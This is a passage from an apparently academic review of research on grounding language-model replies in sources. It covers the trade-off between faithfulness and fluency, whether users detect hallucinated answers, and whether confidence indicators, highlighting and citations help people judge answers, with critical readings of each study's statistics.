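The references made the answers more accurate but less coherent and fluent. The format was probably part of the problem, since the program turned each table row into a string such as "Year is 1985; Song is La det swinge; Artist is Bobbysocks". When asked which song Bobbysocks had performed to win, the model given this row replied, "Yes, they performed to win the song La det swinge", which contains the answer but is clumsy. A larger model would probably handle such input better.

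A model can also misreport a reference it has been given. In another example, the source dated a rise in Spain's immigrant population to 2005, but the model answered 1998. Nakamura and colleagues didn't have raters check replies against the references, so their study measures the effect of access to a source, not the effect of groundedness.

In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) avoided the gap in FaithDial's ratings by having people rate every reply both for support and for how well it fitted the conversation. The second quality, which they call specificity, is close to cooperativeness. Three annotators judged replies to 100 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. T5 with CTRL's control tokens scored 0.907 for support and 0.718 for specificity, while plain T5 scored 0.880 and 0.761. The better-supported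 model again fitted the conversation less well, but the differences are small. The 0.027 difference in support could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

They also found a possible reason for the trade-off. When they hid some of the source's words from T5, its replies fitted the conversation better but were less supported by the source. Hiding parts of the conversation had the opposite effect. However, they measured these changes only with automatic metrics, and later found that improving such metrics didn't reliably improve human ratings.

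Chawla and colleagues' raters judged 88% of plain T5's replies supported, whereas FaithDial's raters found 55.8% of replies from a similar model hallucinated. Much of this gap probably arises because Chawla and colleagues asked only about knowledge of the world, so a reply with a made-up love of surfing could still count as supported. They also had the model search for a likely reply, while Dziri and colleagues drew tokens at random, which tends to produce more unsupported text. A claim that people prefer grounded replies therefore depends heavily on whether small talk counts as ungrounded.

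### Interesting replies with a search step

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters that drafts a reply, searches for support and then revises the draft. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft included a question about whether the user knew that she had inspired the painter Miró. The claim was almost certainly false, since Miró was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After the search, the question was instead about whether the user knew that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The revised question has a source and is just as good a conversation starter.

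Crowdworkers rated whether LaMDA's replies were sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible reply makes sense and doesn't contradict earlier turns, a specific one fits the particular conversation, and an interesting one is likely to "catch someone's attention" or is witty, unexpected or insightful. Raters could call a reply specific only if it was sensible, and interesting only if it was specific. The first two qualities come from earlier research, and the LaMDA researchers added the third. Specificity is needed because sensibleness alone rewards dull agents. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness.

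LaMDA scored 92.3% for sensibleness and 73.2% for groundedness. Groundedness is the share of replies with claims about the world that raters could confirm in an authoritative source. This measure is closer to factuality than FaithDial's, since the source could be any reliable page. Thoppilan and colleagues report that training the model to search improved groundedness without losing the earlier gains in quality. But they measured quality on 1,477 short dialogues and groundedness on 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. Because these were different replies, we can't tell from the ratings whether people found the grounded ones more interesting.

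In a separate test, crowdworkers talked to versions of the model that played Mount Everest or recommended music. Other workers judged 18% of the Everest replies helpful before fine-tuning and 65% after. For music, the share rose from 31% to 57%. A reply counted as helpful only if its information was correct, so the rating partly measures accuracy. The fine-tuning also covered safety and conversational quality, so the improvement can't be attributed to search alone.

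### Better grounding without the copying

*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) is the most comparable recent study and also uses FaithDial conversations. In its example of a familiar problem, someone says Stephen Curry is their favourite basketball player and asks whether the agent knew he had a brother. A typical faithful reply lists Seth Curry's playoff record and the date of his trade to Charlotte, without reacting to what the person said.

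Their method, CoDe, changes how the model picks each token. It runs the model twice, with and without the source, and mixes the results:

$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[\alpha\,\ell_{\text{source}}(y_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{no source}}(y_t)\big],$$

where each $\ell$ is the model's score for the token $y_t$ before the scores become probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the two runs disagree or when the model is more confident with the source. The source therefore has most influence where the facts matter, while the run without it can supply more natural phrasing. A final step favours tokens that are closely related to the source.

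Five annotators compared replies from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on 200 test conversations. For naturalness, they preferred CoDe's replies 1.5 times as often as those from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and 1.9 times as often as those from random sampling. They also judged CoDe's replies more faithful than every alternative's. For creativity, they preferred CoDe 5.5 times as often as CAD, a method that strengthens the source's influence and tends to copy text.

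This is good evidence that replies can be faithful and still seem natural to raters. It doesn't show that faithfulness made the replies seem natural, because CoDe was designed to improve both. The automatic detector HalluJudge passed 90.8% of CoDe's replies and 86.9% of those from greedy decoding, but this is weaker evidence of better faithfulness than it looks, because HalluJudge missed about four in five naturally occurring errors on its own test.

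### Ratings from people who used the agent

In some studies, the raters held the conversations themselves. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021), paid crowdworkers played an assigned character and chatted with either a model that could search the web or one that had no outside knowledge. After each reply, they ticked boxes for whether it was engaging, knowledgeable or factually wrong. Over nearly 100 conversations per model, the model that could search did better on every measure.

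Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) came closer to ordinary use in *WikiChat*. Forty people each chose a recent topic and sent five messages either to WikiChat, which checks its claims against Wikipedia, or to GPT-4 without search. They weren't told which system they were using. They rated each reply from 1 to 5, and crowdworkers later checked the claims.

| Agent | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Average user rating |
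|---|---|---|
| WikiChat | 97.9% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9% | 3.4 |

Users only slightly preferred the better-grounded agent, even though it was far more accurate. The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than reported. The published values ($t = 2.18$, $p = 0.03$) fit a test that treats all 200 ratings as independent, but each person gave five of them. With one average rating per person, the same $t$ would give a $p$ of about 0.036, and $t$ itself might change.

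The comments help explain the ratings. Six people complained that GPT-4 was vague or generic, and only two complained about wrong or outdated replies. In separate tests with simulated users, WikiChat made 3.6 claims per reply and GPT-4 made 2.5. People may therefore have liked WikiChat because it had more to tell them about recent events, which GPT-4 couldn't look up. Some were happy with GPT-4 conversations that contained false statements they hadn't noticed, so accuracy alone can't have determined their ratings.

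Five people complained that WikiChat was slow. In the simulated tests, it took 26.6 seconds per reply, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4. Six others complained that it hadn't directly answered some of their requests, which were for information that Wikipedia didn't contain.

After collecting supported facts, WikiChat drafts a reply, checks it for relevance, naturalness and repetition, and rewrites it. In the simulated tests, this revision raised its scores for relevance, naturalness and amount of information by 0.1 to 0.4 points out of 5. Atlas, an older retrieval-based system that mostly copied from its passages, scored 3.8 for naturalness, and WikiChat scored 4.9. GPT-4 gave these scores, so they're only indirect evidence of what people would think.

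Two recent studies of wellbeing assistants are much smaller. In *Tell Me* (2025), ten people compared versions with and without retrieval. They rated the retrieval version higher for clarity (4.2 compared with 3.5 out of 5), which is the only direct evidence here that a source makes replies clearer. But they rated it slightly lower for groundedness (3.8 compared with 4.0). Two people each scoring it one point lower could account for that difference, and impressions of groundedness may not match a check against the sources. In *Can Virtual Agents Care?* (2026), 21 people found a retrieval-based agent more accurate, reliable and understanding than one without retrieval. The retrieval-based agent also had memory and safety features, either of which could have made it seem more understanding.

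A direct test would need people to rate both supported and unsupported replies in their own conversations. The data for *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) came close to this, with 115 Chinese users rating their satisfaction with 8,060 replies and marking any hallucinations. Their average satisfaction was 4.23 out of 5. But users can only mark the hallucinations they notice, so the data wouldn't show how satisfied they were with replies whose hallucinations they missed.

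## Can users tell when a fluent answer is unsupported?

Users notice many obvious errors but miss most subtle ones, even when researchers ask them to judge accuracy. In most experiments, people read an answer with no source beside it and decide whether it's true. These experiments therefore measure how well people notice false statements, and they would count an unsupported statement that happened to be true as a good answer.

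### Small errors and large ones

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one genuine, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. For one question, the genuine answer was "white", the minor hallucination was a "pale violet hue", and the major one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies were keeping the colour secret.

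Each of 419 people in the US read 18 answers, six of each kind. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. About half also saw a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

| | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Accuracy rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
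| Liked (both groups) | 71.1% | 52.1% | 34.2% |
| Disliked (both groups) | 10.4% | 27.8% | 47.9% |
| Shared (both groups) | 15.1% | 12.3% | 11.4% |

Nahar and colleagues counted a hallucination as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2. Without the warning, participants detected 25.3% of the minor hallucinations and 48.4% of the major ones. With the warning, they detected 31.8% and 57.4%.

The warning barely changed ratings of genuine answers. It raised dislikes from 26.6% to 30.8% of all answers, with the increase coming from the hallucinated ones, but had no significant effect on likes or shares. People may share an answer because it's funny or surprising, and a warning about accuracy doesn't change that.

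The paper compares the detection rates with a chance level of 40%, because two of the five ratings counted as correct. This comparison understates people's ability to tell hallucinations from genuine answers. Someone who rates most answers 4 out of habit will score far below 40% on hallucinations, but can still rate them lower than genuine answers, as these participants did on average. A minor hallucination also keeps much of the genuine answer, so a person who noticed the error might still fairly rate the whole answer "somewhat accurate", which counted as a miss.

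### What people think the model knows

A model can explain an answer just as fluently whether it gives that answer a probability of 45% or 95%. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can detect this difference. Across two experiments, 301 people read models' answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

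The table gives the AUROC from the first experiment, here for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

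They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's confidence matched the models' real accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did. To measure it, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is one of the $M$ bins, $N$ is the total number of answers, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the share of right answers in the bin. If people give 100 answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60 are, the error for that bin is 0.30. For people reading GPT-3.5's explanations the overall error was about 0.29, mostly because they were overconfident.

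Some of that overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure of, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a more reliable assistant would reasonably expect better. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because raising every confidence estimate by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC.

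People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were hardly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (0.600 compared with 0.579).

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all three models, the average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones. *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study with domain-specific prompts, similarly concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

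Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that a medium length might best help users judge an answer. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers by GPT-5, and made the final conclusion wrong in seven of the answers. They left the reasoning above it unchanged, so a careful reader could have caught the error without outside knowledge. The estimated chance of correctly judging a wrong answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. For right answers, it was between 71% and 81%.

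The evidence for an advantage at medium length is weak, though. The seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths, so each length had only two or three on average, and each answered a different problem. One or two easy problems could therefore have produced the peak. Steyvers and colleagues' result is more convincing because they tested the same questions at every length.

### Telling people how sure the model is

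The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The wording didn't depend on the model's real confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated an honest model by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. For a model confidence of $p$ and two thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they kept ratings of

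- "not sure" explanations if $p \leq \theta_1$,
- "somewhat sure" explanations if $\theta_1 < p \leq \theta_2$,
- "sure" explanations if $p > \theta_2$.

Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The same people rated honest and misleading wording side by side, so a model that was always honest might have a larger effect, because users would learn to rely on its wording.

Better judgement of the answers didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People who know an answer is doubtful don't necessarily know the right one, but outside an experiment the doubt could prompt them to look it up.

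Many interfaces would show uncertainty as a label or number instead. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several such indicators, some based on confidence and some on sources, in an experiment with 5,151 people using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators slightly affected people's first impressions of the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct.

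Interviews with eight users suggest that confidence scores may not help much partly because people interpret them differently. If a chatbot put "85% confidence" under its answer about the harbour museum, some interviewees would take this as the probability that the answer is right, some as the share of it that is accurate, and some as the share that comes from the cited source. Only the last reading is about support rather than truth. Several people switched between readings within one interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and so saw no need to check it again.

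Ordinary users were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. None of the experiments described here tested doctors or lawyers checking answers in their own field.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can direct a reader to the words that need checking. *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that sends each ChatGPT answer back to ChatGPT, prompts it to act as an independent fact checker, and highlights whatever it identifies as an error or a subjective statement. The interface also shows sources and a confidence score.

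In a survey, 17 people agreed more strongly that HILL draws attention to possible hallucinations (6.71 out of 7) than that plain ChatGPT does (3.65). But they were also less critical of statements that HILL presented as facts (3.76 compared with 5.12). Leiser and colleagues point out that this could lead users to rely too much on HILL when it misses an error.

HILL's developers tested it on 128 questions, and it got 38 wrong. It highlighted something in 24 of the wrong answers and in 28 of the 90 correct ones. Of the 76 answers with no highlighting, 14 (18%) were wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. An answer with no highlighting therefore deserved a bit more trust, but still needed checking.

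The confidence score was much less useful. HILL calculates it as

$$0.5\,a + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,s + 0.05\,p + 0.05\,m,$$

where $a$ is ChatGPT's rating of the answer's accuracy, $h$ falls with the number of suspected hallucinations, $s$ rises with the number of working source links, and $p$ and $m$ are based on ratings of political slant and paid content. The average score was 83.8 for correct answers and 82.4 for wrong ones, so it told users almost nothing. Many of the five people interviewed nevertheless considered it the most important feature.

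Leiser and colleagues didn't measure whether HILL changed what people did. In an earlier round with mock-up interfaces, seven of nine people thought a general disclaimer served no purpose, mostly because they already knew the information in it. The warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment could lose its effect for the same reason if people saw it every day.

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), highlighting based on factuality scores moved trust in a sensible direction. People who had missed the errors in a plain response trusted the model less after seeing the highlighted version, and people who had noticed them trusted it more. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since people whose first ratings are unusually high or low tend to give more moderate ones later. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment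 in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

Marking the supported parts of an answer can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in an answer that came from the question, so that readers could trace them. People working under a time limit checked the highlighted answers about 24% faster (47 seconds instead of 62) and were better at recognising correct ones. When the answer was wrong, however, the highlights tended to convince them that it was right. An answer can repeat every fact from the question accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

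### Search results beside the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help people notice errors. They divided 560 people into three groups. One saw only questions and answers, one also saw the top three Google results for each question, and one had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, again with deliberate minor and major errors. All ratings are from 1 to 5.

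| What people had | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination | Overall opinion of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Answer and three results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of hallucinated answers by similar amounts. Only people who searched for themselves also gave genuine answers higher ratings, and they were more confident in their judgements of those answers. The quality of the results doesn't explain the difference, since about 91% of both sets contained a correct answer.

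People rated answers with minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale, even though the right answer was usually on the screen. They may not have read the results closely, or they may have seen the error and thought the rest of the answer was good enough.

People who could check the answers also rated the model about 0.2 points lower. The drop was small, but it gives developers a reason not to offer the feature. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may also have annoyed participants, who had no personal interest in the questions. People who wanted the information might appreciate being able to check it.

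### Explanations of a robot's behaviour

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a negative result in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They showed 29 university students the movements of simulated rescue robots, along with explanations of what the robots were doing, most written by a language model. The students marked anything factually incorrect or illogical and predicted the robot's next move. Unlike participants in most of these studies, they could compare the text with something else, the robots' movements.

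Participants were not significantly more likely to mark an explanation as hallucinated when it did contain a hallucination. The estimated odds of marking it were 1.62 times as high as for an explanation without one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish this. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, which covers both complete inability and quite good detection. In their interviews, some students liked an explanation as much as or more than the alternative even though they realised it didn't match the robot's current strategy, because it could have been true of a robot with a different strategy.

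### When nobody asks

In all the studies below, researchers asked people to judge the answers or look for errors.

| Study | Where the errors came from | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, on instruction | Rate the accuracy of each answer |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2025 | Three models, on instruction | Rate the accuracy of each answer |
| Friedman and colleagues | Altered conclusions | Judge whether each answer was correct |
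| Steyvers and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Estimate the chance that each answer was right |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly the model's own mistakes | Mark errors in each explanation |
| Wang and colleagues (described below) | The models' own mistakes | Mark hallucinations in their own conversations |

Deliberate errors could make detection look easier or harder than it is. Few assistants would invent a secret neon green colour, and real mistakes are often about obscure facts that the reader has no way of knowing. But both of Nahar and colleagues' studies took their questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where a false answer may sound more familiar than the true one. Two-thirds of the answers in those studies were hallucinated. People have less reason to be suspicious of an assistant that is usually right, so they probably notice a smaller share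 of its errors.

The likes and shares in the 2024 study are closer to ordinary behaviour because participants chose whether to like or share each answer before rating it. But after the first of the 18 answers, they knew they would be asked about accuracy.

Wang, Geng and colleagues' *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) has the most natural conversations. Its 146 participants held 2,124 conversations with assistants about trips, recipes, gifts and learning new skills, then marked any hallucinations. They marked more than outside annotators did in similar conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that human users are more likely to detect hallucinations. The participants' conversations could equally have contained more hallucinations, since people asked for specific things such as weather forecasts and web addresses, which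 the assistants often got wrong. Nobody independently checked the marks, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

A developer would learn little from what users typed in these conversations. In about 72% of them, the user gave the assistant no feedback, and only 3.3% contained any criticism. A user who spots an error may just move on or stop using the assistant, which looks much the same in a chat log as not noticing the error.

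In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 AI users in the US, most said they check responses at least some of the time, usually by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. But how much people check depends heavily on the situation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thinking aloud in front of a researcher clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those in an online experiment.

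## Do citations help users judge an answer?

Citations can help people who open the cited pages and read them, but few people do, and citations alone can make people trust an answer more. Early search chatbots already gave answers that looked better supported than they were. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They gave each one 1,450 queries, including real Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and paid 34 people to judge the answers.

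### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues measured two things. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they're attached to:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{F + P}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations and $F$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $P$ is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when no single citation fully supports the sentence but all of its citations together do.

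In this invented example, an agent answers a question about the harbour museum in four sentences.

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum opened in 1931 and is free on Sundays." | A history page with the date, and a price list | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| "There's a café on the roof." | A page that doesn't mention a café | No | 0 of 1 |
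| "The museum has a whale skeleton." | None | No | None to count |
| "The number 6 bus stops outside." | A timetable listing the stop, and a history of the bus company | Yes | 1 of 2 |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. An agent could get high recall by citing hundreds of pages after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. An agent that wrote ten sentences and cited a good source for only one would have 100% precision and 10% recall. Neither number measures whether the answer is true, since the price list could be out of date.

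The table below gives the results for the four engines. Overlap is a BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a sentence shares with the passage that supports it.

| Engine | Recall | Precision | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
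| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, yet people rated the answers 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.48 for fluency. (These engines are long out of date, but in 2026 Seo and colleagues still found that 30.6% of citations failed to support the text.)

YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest usefulness rating, and Bing Chat was the reverse. Across the engines, the correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96. Liu and colleagues think this is because some engines copy more from their sources. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, the search results were about biological evolution, and it copied statements from them. Its citations were accurate, but the answer wasn't very useful. Early dialogue models that copied their source had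 the same problem.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can be reproduced from the four averages in the table. If the two measures were unrelated, four points would still give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in 25. For the correlation of 0.80 between overlap and precision, the chance is one in five. Perplexity copied the least but had the second-highest precision, so copying can't fully explain the differences in precision.

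People rated the answers' usefulness before they checked the citations, so the ratings reflect how an answer looks to someone who hasn't read its sources.

### Votes for more citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences from people who asked their own questions. Users typed a question on a website, saw answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and could vote for the better one. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

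They then estimated how features of an answer were associated with winning, using a model of the form

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \beta d,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models and $d$ is the difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient $\beta$ describes how strongly that feature goes with winning. If it's zero, the feature has no association with the vote.

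For citations that supported their claim, $\beta$ was 0.29. A one-unit rise in $d$ multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.29}$, or about 1.34, which turns an even chance into a 57% chance. The differences are normalised, so one unit doesn't mean one extra citation. For irrelevant citations, $\beta$ was 0.27, which also gives about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant association with votes.

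Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. This is plausible, but their analysis is correlational and covers only about 800 conversations, and a language model judged whether each citation supported the claim it was attached to. Longer answers also won more often ($\beta = 0.334$), and they have room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues don't say in the main text whether their regression on citation support controlled for length, so length may explain some of the association between winning and each type of citation.

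Some of the irrelevant citations led to a related page that didn't quite support what the model had written, and a user would have had to read the page to notice. The lack of a significant association for contradicting citations doesn't mean that voters caught them, since there may have been too few cases to detect one.

Users' votes depended on more than citations. Miroyan and colleagues separately compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search, hiding the search version's citations. Users showed no overall preference, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But on questions that asked for a fact, they still preferred the version with search, so the better information must have mattered even without links.

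### Trust in random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to test whether citations themselves change people's opinions. They had 303 people each ask ten questions of their choice, which GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some people got links from a search for the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

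Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the links were random, though less than when the links were relevant. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. The evidence may be somewhat weaker than reported, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten.

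Participants could see a link's web address by hovering over it, and those who did tended to trust the answer less. Among people who checked random links, average trust was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A bad citation may therefore stop raising trust once someone checks it, but people who check could also be more sceptical to begin with.

### Why researchers preferred fewer

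Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern among people judging research answers. Most of their data comes from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote between two answers. The rest comes from ResearchQA, in which annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them compared answers from two models. Judges in both had access to the cited sources.

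Each figure below is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| | SciArena (12,249 comparisons) | ResearchQA (169 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

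A mismatch here means a citation number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or the reverse. Judges could notice this without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

Variety is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. Eight citations score 3 if they go to eight different papers, 1 if they are split evenly between two papers, and 0 if they all go to the same paper.

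This helps to explain the apparent conflict with Search Arena. Hou and colleagues put the variety and number of citations in the same regression, so the negative effect of number applies to extra citations that don't add variety, such as citing the same paper again. Citing a new paper usually raises both. If an answer's lead over its rival grew by one standard deviation on both measures, its chance of winning would fall by roughly 1.7 percentage points in SciArena and rise by 5.2 in ResearchQA. Search Arena's coefficients don't separate number from variety, so an extra citation there may often have meant an extra source.

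The tasks also differed. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same set of retrieved papers, so a longer reference list didn't indicate a more thorough search. In Search Arena, each model ran its own searches, so one that cited more pages may have found more. But the number of citations can also be an arbitrary design choice. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots 30 questions five times each in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, and Claude gave exactly ten references every time.

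The interface could matter too. SciArena's answers cite authors and years in the text, and four such citations in a row make a sentence hard to read. ResearchQA commonly used compact numbers instead, and its judges still preferred fewer citations, so clutter can't be the whole explanation. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four layouts while people wrote essays with an AI system. People who had to click to expand a source read in more frequent bouts, but they cited about as many sources in their essays as people with other layouts.

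Expertise is the most obvious explanation but also the least tested. A researcher may recognise a padded reference list that would impress someone else. Testing this would require having experts and non-experts judge the same answers in the same interface, which none of these studies did.

### Quoting, paraphrasing and the time to check

An answer is easier to check if it quotes its source, but people often find quotations less useful. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off with 480 questions. GPT-4 first wrote an answer by stitching together word-for-word quotes from web pages or supplied texts. It then rewrote that answer in three ways:

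- A *paraphrased* version gives the same information in different words.
- An *entailed* version can leave things out and draw conclusions, but can't add anything that doesn't follow from the quotes.
- An *abstractive* version can also add claims of its own.

The researchers compared these with two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and a separate program then looked for citations. The other was Google's Gemini as of August and September 2024, with its double-check feature turned on.

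One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer joined four sentences about the films and their directors but did not include a yes or no. The entailed answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. That answer is better, but a reader has to combine several sources to check it.

People rated answers as more useful the less they relied on quotation. Worledge and colleagues report that ratings were over 200% higher for GPT-4's answers from memory than for plain lists of source snippets. Ratings on their 1-to-3 scale can't rise by more than 200% without being rescaled, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

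Their counts of citation failures give the following shares of sentences.

| Type of answer | Average words | Fully supported | Cited, but not fully supported | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% | 18% | 38% |
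| Gemini (2024) | 48 | 17% | 13% | 70% |

Readers can see at once when a sentence has no citation. They are more likely to be misled by a sentence whose citation doesn't fully support it, and such sentences were four times as common in entailed answers as in quoted ones.

Worledge and colleagues also timed 31 people as they decided whether a sentence's citations fully supported it. Because some people read faster than others, the researchers divided each time by the same person's average for quoted sentences. Compared with quoted sentences, paraphrased ones took over 40% longer to judge, and sentences GPT-4 wrote from memory took up to three times as long. The pattern remained among fully supported sentences, so bad citations weren't the cause.

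The advantage of quoting was smaller for whole answers, because entailed answers were much shorter. The instructions also told people they could trust every quotation to match its source word for word. Ordinary users have no such guarantee unless the developer checks the quotes, which is easy to do by searching for the exact text. The timings are also shorter than they would be in normal use, because the interface showed the source beside the answer and highlighted the relevant passage.

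This study also weakens the case that useful answers must have inaccurate citations. GPT-4 chose its quotes before writing, and in all four versions, from quoted to abstractive, 95% to 100% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. This percentage, the citation precision, was significantly lower for the two other systems. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the evidence before writing. Their precision measure is more lenient than Liu and colleagues', but they used it for every system, so the comparison is fair.

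### How often people open a source

In ordinary Google searches, people rarely click on the sources cited in an AI summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, examined a month of browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches led to a page with an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages.

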